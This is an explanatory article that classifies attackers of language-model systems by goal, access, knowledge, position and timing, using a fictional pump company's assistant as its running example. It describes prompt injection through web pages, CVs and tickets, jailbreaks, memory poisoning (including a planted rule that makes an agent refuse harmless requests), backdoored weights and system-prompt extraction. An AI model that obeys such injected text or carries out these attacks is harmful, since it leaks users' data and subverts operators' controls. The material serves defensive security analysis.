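# Attacker models for language-model systems: black-box users, poisoners of public content, and adversaries who chain attacks

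## What an attacker model states, and the parts of a language-model system it refers to

A large language model is a program that predicts text one fragment (a token) at a time from the preceding text. Before offering a model to the public, companies usually add standing instructions, a search function, access to files or mailboxes, and sometimes a store of notes from earlier sessions. The model and these additions together form a language-model system, which engineers call an agent when it chooses and carries out actions over several steps. An attacker model is a statement of what an adversary of such a system wants, what they can write to or observe, what they know about its design, and how much effort they can spend.

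We can't say whether a system is secure without an attacker model. Consider the claim that no attacker can use a chatbot that searches the web and sends email to obtain someone else's conversation. Suppose the company running the chatbot has isolated its sessions properly, so that the software never loads one person's conversation into another person's session. The claim is then true if the attacker is only a user, because even if they talk the model into almost anything, the only conversation they can steal is their own. It can easily be false if the attacker writes web pages. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, gives the example of a user who asks about last night's basketball game, where one of the search results tells the model to email the conversation history to a stranger. If the model complies, the page's author gets the user's conversation.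 Session isolation doesn't prevent this, because the theft happens inside the victim's own session.

A threat model is wider than an attacker model, though people often use the terms interchangeably. It describes the assets worth protecting, the trust boundaries (the points where information passes between parties with different levels of trust) and one or more attackers. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), written for the security consultancy NCC Group, gives an example. A server holds protected records, and both the language model and a customer-facing interface can query it. Customers can reach only the interface, which also passes their text to the model. The attacker is a customer who wants other people's records. If the model can read several customers' financial records at once to compare them, it can reach data that the interface would refuse to give that customer.

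That excess access is a vulnerability, a flaw that exists whether or not anyone exploits it. An attack is a series of steps that exploits the flaw. How much the flaw matters depends on the attacker model. It matters very little, for example, if the only people whose text reaches the model are clerks who may already read all the records.

### The parts of the system, in the order data flows

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists four capabilities an attacker may have: control of training data, query access, control of resources the system reads, and control of the model. Each capability refers to some part of the system, so the parts need to be listed, along with who can write to them. Listing the parts also helps designers place safeguards. Chu (2026) points out in *A Systematic Survey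 of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that lists of attack types do not show where a safeguard should go. A numerical perturbation of the model's inputs and a poisoned document in its memory both count as "adversarial inputs", but they need safeguards in different components.

The first part is the training data, much of which the developer scrapes from public sources, so anyone with a web page may have written a small part of it. The data is too large to inspect closely. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters might need 11 trillion tokens. Later stages of training use smaller collections, such as example answers written by people and human judgements about which of two answers is better. Paid contributors often produce this data, but a company that trains on its users' ratings gives them a small influence too.

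Training produces the weights, the numerical parameters that determine how the model behaves. Normally only the developer can change them. But a developer who publishes the weights lets anyone alter a copy, and one who sells fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own data) lets customers alter their own copies. Removing the safeguards from one copy doesn't change the copies other people are using, but it does affect people who build a product on the altered copy.

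The remaining parts are used while the system runs. The system prompt holds standing instructions that give the application's purpose, its rules and the available tools. Only the application's builder can write the system prompt, but users can often get a model to recite it, so an attacker model has to treat read access and write access separately.

The person at the keyboard sends the user message but may not have written all of it. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) describes a website that secretly adds text to whatever a visitor copies from it, so the visitor pastes a stranger's instructions into a chat as part of their own message. Application builders can create similar confusion by putting their own task and someone else's document in a single message. Wallace and colleagues advise them to put the task in the system message instead.

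Retrieved content is text that the system fetches because it seems relevant to the query, such as a web page, an office document or a passage from a database. This arrangement is usually called retrieval-augmented generation. Whoever wrote the content has some influence over whether a search returns it. Greshake and colleagues mention search-engine optimisation as a way to push a page up the results. They also found that a browser's built-in assistant picked up page text that was invisible to the human reader. Email is easier still for an outsider, who can send the text without waiting for a search.

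Tool outputs are what other software returns when the model calls it, such as search results, the output of a program, or a reply from another company's service. Retrieved content often arrives this way. A tool is only as trustworthy as the people who can put text into its output. For example, anyone who knows the email address can put text into what a mail reader returns, while no outsider writes any part of a calculator's result.

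Memory carries text from one session to the next. The system usually writes it, but what it saves comes from what it has read, so a memory can contain text from anyone who wrote to the earlier parts. Greshake and colleagues noted in 2023 that an attacker's text could persist by causing the system to copy it into memory. Chu describes a document from a routine web search that corrupts an agent's long-term memory and affects an unrelated session weeks later.

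Actions are the last stage. The model only produces text, and the surrounding software turns that text into a reply on a screen, a database update or a sent email, using whatever credentials the company has given it. Outsiders don't write to this stage directly. In an agent, though, the result of each action goes back to the model as input, so whatever a tool returns at one step can affect the next.

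### One context for instructions and data

All the run-time text, from the system prompt to the latest tool output, goes into a single sequence called the context. Special markers show where each message begins and ends, and developers train models to treat the messages differently. But the markers are part of the same sequence, and there is no separate channel for instructions that data cannot enter. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the security weaknesses of language-model applications to this, and compare it to the flaw behind SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

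In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the user's data to the database separately, so the database engine never interprets the data as a command. A language model has no equivalent, because it only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the system to approve it. The recruiter's instruction and the candidate's line are both text in the context, so the candidate may be able to control what the system does without ever having had access to it.

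Wallace and colleagues took a more hopeful view in 2024. They compared the models of the time to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, and proposed training a model to rank instructions by source. In their tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, defence against extraction of the system prompt improved by 63%, and robustness to jailbreaks rose by over 30% even though the training set contained no jailbreaks. These gains are large, but training only makes an attack less likely to work, whereas a parameterised query rules it out. David C therefore has the stronger argument on the narrow question of whether a boundary exists inside the context.

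Wallace and colleagues trained their model to ignore every instruction it finds in data while browsing the web, but they warn that a model that never followed instructions from less privileged sources would lose much of its usefulness. For example, somebody who asks an assistant to work through a repair guide wants it to follow the guide's instructions. The model therefore has to distinguish instructions that serve the user's request from those that subvert it, which is difficult because both are written in ordinary prose.

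### Who attacks whom

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and researchers at first assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues instead placed instructions in material that a system would later read for someone else. The attack worked against Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and applications they had built on GPT-4. Simon Willison credited them with the name "indirect prompt injection" on his blog in April 2023. Greshake's team compared processing retrieved text to executing arbitrary code, and noted that the attacker needs only modest technical skill and almost no knowledge of the model or control over it.

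In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who crosses the boundary between user and application builder, for example by getting a translation service to do unrelated work. In an indirect injection, the attacker is a third party, who may not even have an account, and who crosses the boundary between content and the user's instructions. The user is often the one harmed.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something it was trained, or told in its system prompt, to refuse. The attacker is usually the user again, but here they get past a limit that the developer or the application's builder has set on the model's output. Definitions vary. Vassilev and colleagues treat jailbreaks as one kind of direct attack. Wallace and colleagues observe that a jailbreak often doesn't conflict with any earlier instruction, because it targets behaviour the model learned in training,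 while *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) describes it as a user's instruction meant to override a system instruction to be safe. An attack can also fit more than one category. If hidden text in a web page gets an assistant to produce forbidden material, the attack is an indirect injection by its route and a jailbreak by its effect. The route is more useful for an attacker model because it determines who can attempt the attack.

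Indirect injection is dangerous mainly because of the authority the system holds. Security engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks it. The model in the NCC Group example, with its access to several customers' records, could become one. So could a mail assistant that follows instructions in an incoming message to forward an inbox that it is allowed to read but the sender is not. David C argues that designers can fix a classical confused deputy but that language models are "inherently confusable". On this view, it is prudent to estimate the damage as if the attacker had direct control of the system's tools.

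Model providers publish an order of precedence for conflicting instructions. The developer who trained the model comes first, followed by the operator who built the application, the user, and then the environment, which is everything the system reads from pages, files and tools. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* calls the top three (Anthropic, operators and users) principals, and calls the graded trust it places in them the "principal hierarchy". OpenAI uses "developer" to mean the operator, not the company that trained the model. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, thezvi's commentary on the first version of OpenAI's rules for model behaviour, gives the order as platform, developer, user, tool, and quotes a rule that instructions inside attachments and tool outputs count as information by default.

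A lower-ranked party can sometimes override a higher-ranked instruction. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) separates fixed rules from defaults that users or developers may override. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a user who asks for a mocking "roast" will generally get it despite a default against abuse, but nobody in the conversation can lift the rule against helping with a bomb. The lowest rank is clearer. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) maps the message types of four widely used programming interfaces, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, onto three levels, and puts tool results lowest even when the interface delivers them inside a user message.

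Labels on messages are still coarse. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* defines privilege as a property of an instruction and notes that one message can contain several instructions. A tool result that includes both a colleague's note and a stranger's complaint gets a single level. The order also ranks authority rather than honesty, so a user outranks a web page even though either may be the adversary.

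### The company assistant

Dunmoor Pumps is a fictional company that sells and repairs garden pumps. Customers use its assistant through a chat box on its website, and support staff use the same assistant through a console. Both interfaces use the same model and web search, and in both the assistant lists the web pages it used for an answer.

| Part | At Dunmoor | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|
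| Training data and weights | A general-purpose model that Dunmoor rents | The model's developer; indirectly, people whose public text the developer collects |
| System prompt | Tone, refund policy, instructions for using the tools | Dunmoor's engineers |
| User message | Questions in the chat box or the console | Customers; staff |
| Retrieved web pages | Manuals, repair forums, hobbyists' blogs | The pages' authors; on an open forum, anyone who registers |
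| Support tickets, which reach the model as tool outputs | Complaints, questions and attachments | Anyone who fills in the form or writes to the support address; staff, who add notes |
| Memory | A running summary of each customer's case | The assistant, from conversations and tickets |
| Actions | Replies, ticket updates, outgoing mail | Nobody directly; the software acts on the model's output |

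The assistant's permissions differ between customer and staff sessions. In a customer's session, it can look up that customer's orders and tickets, and can send mail only to the address on the customer's account. In a staff session, it can read every ticket and customer record and send mail from the support mailbox to any address. Ordinary software outside the model enforces these limits by checking who has logged in before it runs a tool call.

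## How attackers are classified by goal, access, knowledge and persistence

Dunmoor's engineers know who can write to each part of their assistant. They can't test it against every customer, forum member and hobbyist, so they need to group attackers so that they can learn something about the whole group by testing against one member. Current schemes sort attackers by what they want, what they can reach, what they know and how long their attack lasts.

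Such schemes are older than language models. Vassilev and colleagues date the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against a program that wrote signatures for computer worms, and 2008, against a spam filter. Their taxonomy for predictive systems like these, which sort or score inputs, lists three attacker goals and six capabilities. An attacker may control some of the training data, its labels, the model's parameters, the learning algorithm's source code or the inputs the finished model classifies, or may only be able to send queries.

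The list for generative models is shorter and divides up the inputs differently. Someone who puts a sticker on a stop sign controls most of the input that a sign-reading model relies on. A language-model system reads text from several parties, any of whom could be the attacker, so the generative list separates people who send queries (query access) from people who write the documents the system fetches (resource control).

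### What the attacker wants

Someone who attacks availability wants to keep other people from getting timely use of the system. At Dunmoor, a page on a repair forum might set the assistant a long and pointless task before it answers, or stop it from using its search tool by claiming that the tool is forbidden. Someone who attacks integrity wants the system to do its job wrongly in a way that benefits the attacker, for example by recommending a fraudulent spare-parts shop. Someone who attacks privacy wants restricted information. Security engineers usually call this confidentiality, and Vassilev and colleagues use "privacy" to cover theft of both the model's weights and customers' records.

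They add a fourth goal, misuse, in which the attacker tries to get around the owner's restrictions on a system's output. It applies only to generative models, since an attacker can't get a spam filter, for example, to write a phishing email. Chu keeps to the three older goals and classifies jailbreaks under integrity. The separate category seems worth having because the victims differ. An attacker who corrupts the assistant's advice harms the customer who relies on it, whereas a user who gets it to write a phishing email will usually harm someone with no connection to Dunmoor.

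Defenders can't infer an attacker's goal from the technique alone. According to Vassilev and colleagues, indirect prompt injection can serve at least three of the four goals.

These four goals also mostly describe where an attack ends up, not the stages on the way. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, divides seven goals into enablers and outcomes. Data theft, fraud and wasted resources are outcomes. Privilege escalation (gaining permissions the attacker did not start with), persistence and tampering with the supply chain are enablers, because they mostly help the attacker carry out later stages. Subverting the system's integrity can be either. If an attacker gets a false note into a Dunmoor customer's case summary, an engineer who looks only for stolen data will find nothing wrong, but the assistant will read that note in the customer's next session.

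### What the attacker can reach

Query access varies more between attackers than the other three capabilities in the NIST taxonomy. Vassilev and colleagues grade it by how much control the user has over the generation and how much information the system returns. Some programming interfaces let customers set the temperature, which governs how randomly the model picks each token, or apply a logit bias, which raises or lowers the odds of particular tokens. Some also return the probability the model gave to each token, or several alternative answers. Dunmoor's chat box offers none of this. Query access may therefore be much more useful to one attacker than to another, since an attacker who sees probabilities can tell whether a failed attempt was close to working.

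*ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems kept by the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, treats access to the model as something the attacker has to gain. Levels of access range from full knowledge of the model's internals to access to the physical environment where the system collects its data, such as the street in front of a camera. In between, an attacker may reach the model through a public programming interface or only through a product built on it. An attacker may also use different levels of access at different stages of one attack.

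That last point matters a good deal for a company like Dunmoor, which rents its model. A customer using the chat box has indirect access, which may still reveal details of the model through logs or metadata, as MITRE's *AI-Enabled Product or Service* notes. The same customer can probably open an account with the model's developer. MITRE's *AI Model Inference API Access* points out that many systems share vulnerabilities because they rely on the same models, so an adversary can look for jailbreaks through the developer's interface and then try them on the applications. Dunmoor's logs would not show the earlier attempts. Not every jailbreak that works through the developer's interface will work on Dunmoor's assistant, which has its own system prompt and tools, but limiting a customer's messages to the chat box won't limit how many attempts they make through the developer.

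The same web page can give an attacker training data control if a developer scrapes it for a training set, or resource control if an assistant fetches it during a conversation.

Vassilev and colleagues classify both people who download open weights and people who use a public fine-tuning service as having model control. The cases below show that this broad category needs dividing.

### What the attacker knows

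Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, its architecture and, where relevant, its defences. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, but justify it as a way to test a system against the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond what the ordinary interface shows. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical, since anyone who can use the system can attempt one. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters, or the parameters but not the training data.

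This scale is harder to apply to language-model systems because an attacker may know about the model, the system built around it, or both. If anyone can download the weights of the model Dunmoor rents, a stranger can know every parameter without knowing the refund policy the assistant follows. A former Dunmoor engineer may know the system prompt and every tool but have never looked at the weights. Both are grey-box attackers, but they would try quite different things, so it is more useful to list what each of them knows than to give them the same label.

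An attacker's knowledge can also change. Vassilev and colleagues note that stealing a model by querying it is often a step toward other attacks, because an attacker who has reconstructed the weights and architecture can then use methods that require them.

### Where the attacker stands

Goal, access and knowledge don't specify an attacker's relation to the system, which Chu adds as a separate dimension called position. An external attacker has no access to the system but can place content where the system will read it. A semi-trusted principal, such as a malicious user, has legitimate but limited access. A supply-chain attacker compromises an upstream component, such as a model, tool or framework.

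Chu also sorts the participants into six classes: developer, operator, user, peer agent (another AI agent that works with this one), supply-chain actor and environment. Using a method from earlier work on machine-learning security by Papernot and colleagues, Chu asks what follows if each actor in turn is dishonest. A dishonest developer could poison the model in training, and a dishonest operator could connect it to harmful tools. Chu considers a defence unsound if it assumes all six are honest.

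Other writers divide the field according to the system in front of them. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Taming OpenClaw*, studied an agent that people direct through messaging apps and that can run commands on its host machine and load third-party plugins. They consider three attackers:

- The external-content attacker has no direct access and works only through material the agent reads, such as a web page, a file or a reply from another service.
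- The supply-chain attacker distributes a booby-trapped plugin or compromises the repository it comes from.
- The malicious tenant is an authorised user of a shared installation who tries to get out of their own compartment and into other people's memory, or to run commands on the system itself.

Dunmoor's session isolation has to keep out the malicious tenant. Deng and colleagues trust the agent's core program, the operating system and hardware, and the model's weights, and they exclude attacks on those weights. They also assume that no attacker can see the model's internal workings. This is reasonable for an agent that runs on a closed model, but much less so for one that runs on a downloadable model, because an attacker can run the same weights on their own hardware and inspect how the model works.

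Dehghantanha lists five classes of attacker, adding insiders and compromised outside services such as a hijacked email account. The "malicious content provider" may not be a user of the system at all. Dehghantanha uses "external attacker" for someone who sends the agent prompts like any other user, while Chu uses it for someone who can't. An engineer who reads in one paper that a defence stops external attackers, but applies the other paper's definition, will protect the wrong entry point.

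### How long the attack lasts

Chu's fourth dimension is persistence, which separates a single interaction from a sustained campaign. Chu then refines this into timing classes, based on the time between when an attacker's text or data is introduced and when it does harm.

| Class | Length of the gap | Where to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| T1, instantaneous | None: both happen in the same call to the model | That one call |
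| T2, session-persistent | Several turns, ending within the session | The whole session |
| T3, cross-session | At least one session boundary, bridged by stored memory | Memory records across sessions |
| T4, not bounded by sessions | Indefinite: either a slow drift in behaviour, or a trigger hidden in the weights | Behaviour over hundreds of sessions; for a hidden trigger, possibly nowhere before it fires |

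T3 is hard to detect because the harmful note looks like an ordinary memory write and later an ordinary memory read, and no single session contains both. T4 covers different kinds of cases. Its drifting variety has no planted text and may have no attacker, so it fits better in a wider threat model than in a model of an adversary.

Chu's scheme measures persistence from when an attack enters the model's context, so it puts all classical prompt injection in T1, including the indirect kind. If somebody publishes a page in March and an assistant reads it in June, the attack still counts as instantaneous, because the text enters the context and takes effect in the same call. This makes sense for a defender who is watching the model, since there is nothing to see until June. It is less useful to a defender who wants to know how long an attacker has to keep trying. In this example, the attacker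 may work for one afternoon, while the page stays available for months. The scheme treats the persistence of the attacker's effort and the persistence of the planted material as one property, although they are separate.

Dehghantanha instead classifies persistence by location. An injected prompt lasts for a session, while poisoned material can survive in a search index or in an agent's working files or memory. A compromised plugin can persist through its update channel. This scheme is less precise about how long an attack lasts, but people cleaning up after one can use it to decide where to start.

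### Comparing two attackers

It would be convenient to rank all these attackers from weakest to strongest and test only against the strongest. A small amount of notation shows why that doesn't work. Write an attacker as a tuple (W, O, K, b), where

- W is the set of places they can write to,
- O is the set of things they can observe,
- K is the set of facts they know about the system, and
- b is the most they can spend, with queries, working hours and computing time all converted into money.

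The goal is not part of the tuple because goals don't include one another the way sets of permissions can. Separating W from O is useful because query access combines them. A chat user writes and then sees the reply, but someone who plants a web page normally sees no output, so they need another way to get stolen data out.

Attacker A is at least as strong as attacker B, written A ≥ B, when A's tuple includes B's on every component:

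W(B) ⊆ W(A), O(B) ⊆ O(A), K(B) ⊆ K(A) and b(B) ≤ b(A).

This relation is a partial order. Every attacker is at least as strong as themselves. If A ≥ B and B ≥ A, the corresponding sets contain each other and the budgets are equal, so the tuples are identical. If A ≥ B and B ≥ C, then A ≥ C, because set inclusion and the ordering of budgets are both transitive.

If A ≥ B, then A can do anything B does by leaving its extra access unused, so a system that keeps A from a given goal also keeps B from it. If Dunmoor's assistant had passed its tests against a customer who knew the whole system prompt, Dunmoor could skip the same tests against a customer who knew nothing about the assistant.

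But the order is only partial, and the two attackers who matter most to Dunmoor are incomparable. The black-box user can write messages in their own chat sessions and read the replies. The content poisoner can write posts on a public forum and, in the simplest case, observes nothing. The user's W doesn't contain forum posts and the poisoner's W doesn't contain chat messages, so neither attacker is at least as strong as the other. This remains true even if either has unlimited money or perfect knowledge. Testers who type hostile messages into the chat box will therefore learn very little about what a hostile forum post can do, however many Dunmoor hires.

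The weakest attacker at least as strong as both the user and the poisoner has the union of each pair of their sets and the larger of their two budgets. This is a person who has an account with Dunmoor and also posts on the forum. A system that withstands the user and the poisoner separately may not withstand this combined attacker. Dunmoor's assistant lists the pages it used for each answer, so a user can find out which forum thread it uses for questions about a jammed impeller. A poisoner without an account has to guess the thread, while one with an account can look it up and then post in it.

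Chu is inconsistent about whether attackers can be ranked by position. Chu writes that the actor classes are not totally ordered, and gives the example of a malicious operator and a malicious supply-chain actor, who expose different parts of the system and call for different controls. But an accompanying diagram arranges every dimension except the goal, including position, from the weakest adversary to the strongest. The diagram is misleading because positions such as customer and blogger differ in kind and can't be ranked by strength.

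The tuple also has weaknesses. It treats access as fixed, whereas a chained attack adds to W and O as it proceeds. Published schemes help least with its last component. Vassilev and colleagues include no dimension for effort, and Deng and colleagues say only that their adversary is "computationally bounded", which rules out little beyond breaking strong encryption.

### Five attacks, classified

The following attacks between them cover all four goals and all four capabilities in the NIST scheme. Position and timing follow Chu's definitions.

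| Attack | Goal | Capability | Position | Least knowledge needed | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer leads a chatbot over several turns into producing something its rules forbid | Misuse | Query access | Semi-trusted (user) | Black-box | T2 |
| A web page gets an assistant to send the reader's conversation to the page's author | Privacy | Resource control | External | Black-box | T1 |
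| A user plants a false rule in an agent's memory, and it refuses harmless requests in later sessions | Availability | Query access | Semi-trusted (user) | Black-box | T3 |
| Pages scraped for training teach a coding model to suggest insecure code when a certain phrase appears | Integrity | Training data control | External, or supply chain | Black-box | T4 |
| Someone publishes a model with a hidden trigger for other companies to build on | Integrity | Model control | Supply chain | White-box | T4 |

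Deng and colleagues demonstrated the memory attack in OpenClaw, where a planted rule of this kind blocked harmless requests. Chu cites an experiment called MINJA, which used only queries to insert false records into agents' memories and succeeded 98.2% of the time. Unlike the jailbreak in the first row, which uses the same capability and position, the memory attack can continue after the customer closes the window.

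The scraped pages have two entries under position because Chu's definitions allow both. Their author is external, since they only publish content and have no access to the system, but they compromise an upstream component. The published model clearly belongs to the supply chain. Its creator starts with complete control over the weights, and Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors in such models survived both further fine-tuning and additional safety training. Both attacks leave a similar trigger in the weights, but they rely on different careless choices by the victim, of training data in the first case and of a model in the second.

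### Cases that strain the categories

Suppose a Dunmoor customer writes a public review of a pump and hides an instruction in it. Six weeks later another customer asks the assistant whether that pump is noisy, and the assistant retrieves the review. Under the NIST definitions, the reviewer is exercising resource control, despite having an account and a purchase history, because the second customer is the primary user of this session. MITRE's narrower label, "triggered" prompt injection, may also apply. It covers text that an attacker has left in the victim's environment and that a user's action or some other event sets off, but MITRE reserves it for agents.

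The timing is T1 if the assistant fetches the review again for each question. If the assistant copies a sentence from the review into the second customer's case summary and acts on that sentence the following week, the timing becomes T3, even though the reviewer has done nothing more.

In the notation above, the reviewer's W contains their own chat messages and their own public reviews. "Customer" describes a business relationship that comes with several kinds of access, and the confusion came from treating it as the name of an attacker. Support tickets raise the same issue, since any customer who files one is writing text for a staff member's session. Almost every customer of a company with a review page or a ticket form is already the combined attacker, at least in a small way.

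A person who runs an open-weight model on their own computer poses a different problem for the scheme. They have white-box knowledge and model control, and MITRE notes that people use public registries to share versions with the refusals removed. In Chu's terms, this person is both operator and user, and has some of the developer's powers. Misuse is the only NIST goal that obviously applies.

If Dunmoor rents a hosted copy of the same model, the same person knows Dunmoor's weights exactly but can't change them. The "model control" label must therefore specify which copy they control, or it will wrongly suggest that they can change the model behind Dunmoor's assistant. They can still search for hostile inputs on their own copy, where they can see all of the model's internals. Vassilev and colleagues report that inputs found on open models can also work on closed ones.

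The fine-tuning customer also counts as having model control, although they never see the parameters and can change them only through the training examples they supply. This access could equally be called training data control over a single copy of the model. In the tuple, W contains the fine-tuning examples for that copy and K contains no weights, so the customer can alter the weights without knowing them and remains largely black-box.

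A fine-tuning customer who sells a product built on the altered copy also becomes a supply-chain attacker to their own subscribers. Fine-tuning poses a privacy risk too. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack that used it to extract personal information from a model's original training data.

### Objections to the schemes

Two incidents support Chu's complaint that a list of attack types doesn't show where a safeguard belongs. In one, a connector between AI agents and the Postmark email service sent copies of outgoing mail to an outsider. In the other, a file in a software project led GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, to run an attacker's code. The widely used list of risks from OWASP, a software security non-profit, puts both under insecure plugin design, but Chu argues that they need different remedies. The company in the Postmark case should have verified the connector before installing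 it, and the Copilot case called for isolating what the tools return.

The complaint is fair when applied to a list of attack types. It is weaker against the NIST capabilities, because each of them names something the attacker writes to, which at least hints at where a control could go. These names can still be too vague. "Resource control" covers a blog post, a shared spreadsheet and an incoming email, which at Dunmoor would pass through different software with different owners. A W that lists actual places separates the two incidents, since one attacker could write to a package that companies install and the other to a file that an assistant reads. Chu goes further, dividing an agent into seven layers and claiming that a control confined to one layer can't detect an attack confined to another. That claim is much stronger, and naming places is useful whether or not it holds.

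A more serious problem with the NIST scheme is its scope. Vassilev and colleagues limit it to attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning, and leave attacks on the surrounding platform to conventional security taxonomies. Real attackers can combine the two. Somebody might use an ordinary bug in Dunmoor's ticket form to make a message look as if it came from a colleague, let the assistant read it in a staff session, and collect customer records by email. The NIST scheme has a category for the step where the assistant reads the message, but the bug in the form belongs in a conventional taxonomy, so an engineer who uses only one of them will miss part of the attack. Ordinary bugs are not rare in this software. Dehghantanha cites a study of 11 frameworks for building language-model applications that found 19 flaws allowing an attacker to run code.

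MITRE's catalogues deal with this better. ATLAS lists conventional techniques such as phishing and the exploitation of public-facing software beside prompt injection, and cross-references them to ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of intrusions into ordinary computer systems. It also has headings for privilege escalation and for lateral movement, which means getting from one compromised system into another. It describes agents as valuable targets for lateral movement because they commonly hold more permissions than a standard user account. ATT&CK has been expanding to cover AI, and MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October includes AI-focused techniques among the additions. The drawback of these catalogues is their size. With an entry for every technique, they are good for describing a chained attack after somebody has carried it out, but unlike the NIST scheme, they don't give a defender four or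 five questions to ask about a system that nobody has attacked yet.

Chu's survey is open to a different doubt because it draws conclusions about the whole research field from one person's classifications. Chu assigned 116 papers to a grid of seven layers and four timing classes. Some papers had more than one entry, for a total of 144. Only 9 entries (6.3%) combined one of the three highest layers (coordination between agents, the ecosystem of plugins and packages, and governance) with one of the two slowest timing classes. Chu concludes that researchers have neglected the most severe threats. Chu acknowledges that no second person coded the papers and does not claim that the count in any single cell is accurate to better than one paper either way.

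When a paper could go in two places, Chu chose the lower layer and the faster timing class, which moved papers out of the region that turned out to be nearly empty. Chu also waived the usual minimum of 20 citations for 26 recent papers because they dealt with thinly covered areas, which had the opposite effect. Chu reports that the region's share stays below 9% when the assignments are varied, so the region is probably thin, but the exact figure deserves little weight.

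A second coder would also have tested the definitions. Chu defines an external attacker as someone with no access to the system, and gives the example of someone who uses GCG. This method uses a model's internals to compute a string of characters that gets the model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. But a person who pastes such a string into a chat window is a user, and another reader could reasonably have classified them as semi-trusted.

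## The black-box user

The black-box user has an account and can send a limited number of queries. They see what the system returns, but not the weights, the system prompt or the software around the model. In the notation above, K contains what any member of the public could find out, and b covers the price of the queries and the attacker's time. A Dunmoor customer typing into the chat box is a black-box user. The same customer becomes a stronger attacker once they file a support ticket that a staff session will read.

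Published versions of this attacker differ slightly. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of system-prompt extraction, assumes the attacker knows only that there is a language model behind a chat interface. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) lets the attacker see more of the model's output but assumes they learn nothing from how long the service takes to answer. Real users can time the replies, so some could find out more than the attacker in that study.

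### Grades of query access

| Grade of access | What the user gets | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Replies only | The text of each answer | The system prompt, the refusal rules, text the model memorised in training |
| Visible workings | Lists of sources, names of tools, results of tool calls | The pages the system consults and the actions it can take |
| Sampling controls | Temperature, logit bias | The model's scores for individual tokens, after many queries |
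| Token probabilities | The model's odds for several candidate tokens | With logit bias, parameters of the model's last layer |
| Many accounts | The same outputs in much greater quantity | Enough examples to train an imitation |
| Fine-tuning | A private copy that changes with the user's examples | Personal information from the original training data |

Dunmoor's customers get replies and a list of sources. These grades of access can't be ranked on a single scale, since someone with a thousand accounts may never see a token probability.

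Fine-tuning falls between query access and model control, because the user's inputs change a copy of the weights. A user can also gain something close to model control without the provider's help through distillation, which means collecting the model's replies and training their own model on them. The new model only approximates the original, but the user owns it and can inspect all of it.

*Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs* (2026) describes using a local approximation of a coding model to extract secrets from it. Coding models may have memorised passwords and access keys that programmers left in public code. Earlier audits mostly assumed that the auditor could see weights or token probabilities. The researchers instead trained the approximation using only the target model's replies, then used the approximation's internals to guide the extraction. They report recovering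 masked credentials from three deployed systems. Hiding token probabilities therefore makes extraction harder but doesn't necessarily prevent it.

### What a user can learn before attacking

Most attackers start by finding out what they are dealing with, which security engineers call reconnaissance. Without appearing hostile, a Dunmoor customer can note which forum threads the assistant cites. The customer can also ask it to email a neighbour and learn from the refusal that it has a mail tool and that something restricts which addresses it can email.

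Knowing the system prompt would save a black-box user much work. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito, 2023) measured how often a user could recover one. It tested prompts from three collections on 11 models, with an attacker who could make about 100 queries and saw no token probabilities. Because a model may invent a plausible prompt, a second, smaller model compared the answers to different queries and picked the one that agreed best with the rest. An extraction counted as approximately successful if it recovered at least 90% of the prompt's tokens in order.

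By this measure the attack recovered 86% of the prompts given to GPT-4 and 68% of those given to Alpaca-7B, the most resistant model. Recovering a prompt from GPT-4 cost less than a dollar. The researchers also tried to identify the model behind a service by comparing its replies with those of six candidates. They were right 71.7% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing. Someone attacking Dunmoor could use this method to learn which developer's interface to practise on.

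System prompts have since become longer, and attackers can automate the questioning. One of the 2023 collections excluded prompts of more than 256 tokens, whereas Zheng and colleagues report a 6,973-token prompt for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They built an attacking agent that chooses among 28 ways of asking and learns which work on each target. With 20 attempts per model, they claim success on all 41 commercial models they tried.

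That claim is weaker than it sounds, because success for these 41 models meant that a model's answers to different questions were similar enough to one another. A model can pass that test by making up the same thing each time. Only 2% of the extractions were verbatim, and 68% contained little more than the model's identity and generic principles. Eleven of the models named the wrong developer, which suggests they were repeating something from training. The researchers reached the models through a reseller's API, where a bare model may have no hidden prompt to reveal.

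Their tests against known prompts are more informative. On four leading models, the extracted text had an average similarity to the real prompt of 0.719 (1 means identical in meaning). An instruction not to reveal the prompt reduced this to 0.676, and a detailed description of the attacks reduced it to 0.587. These scores don't measure the share of the prompt that leaked, and two prompts for similar assistants would be somewhat similar anyway. But the instruction achieved little, and on Claude Opus 4.5 the score rose slightly when the researchers added it.

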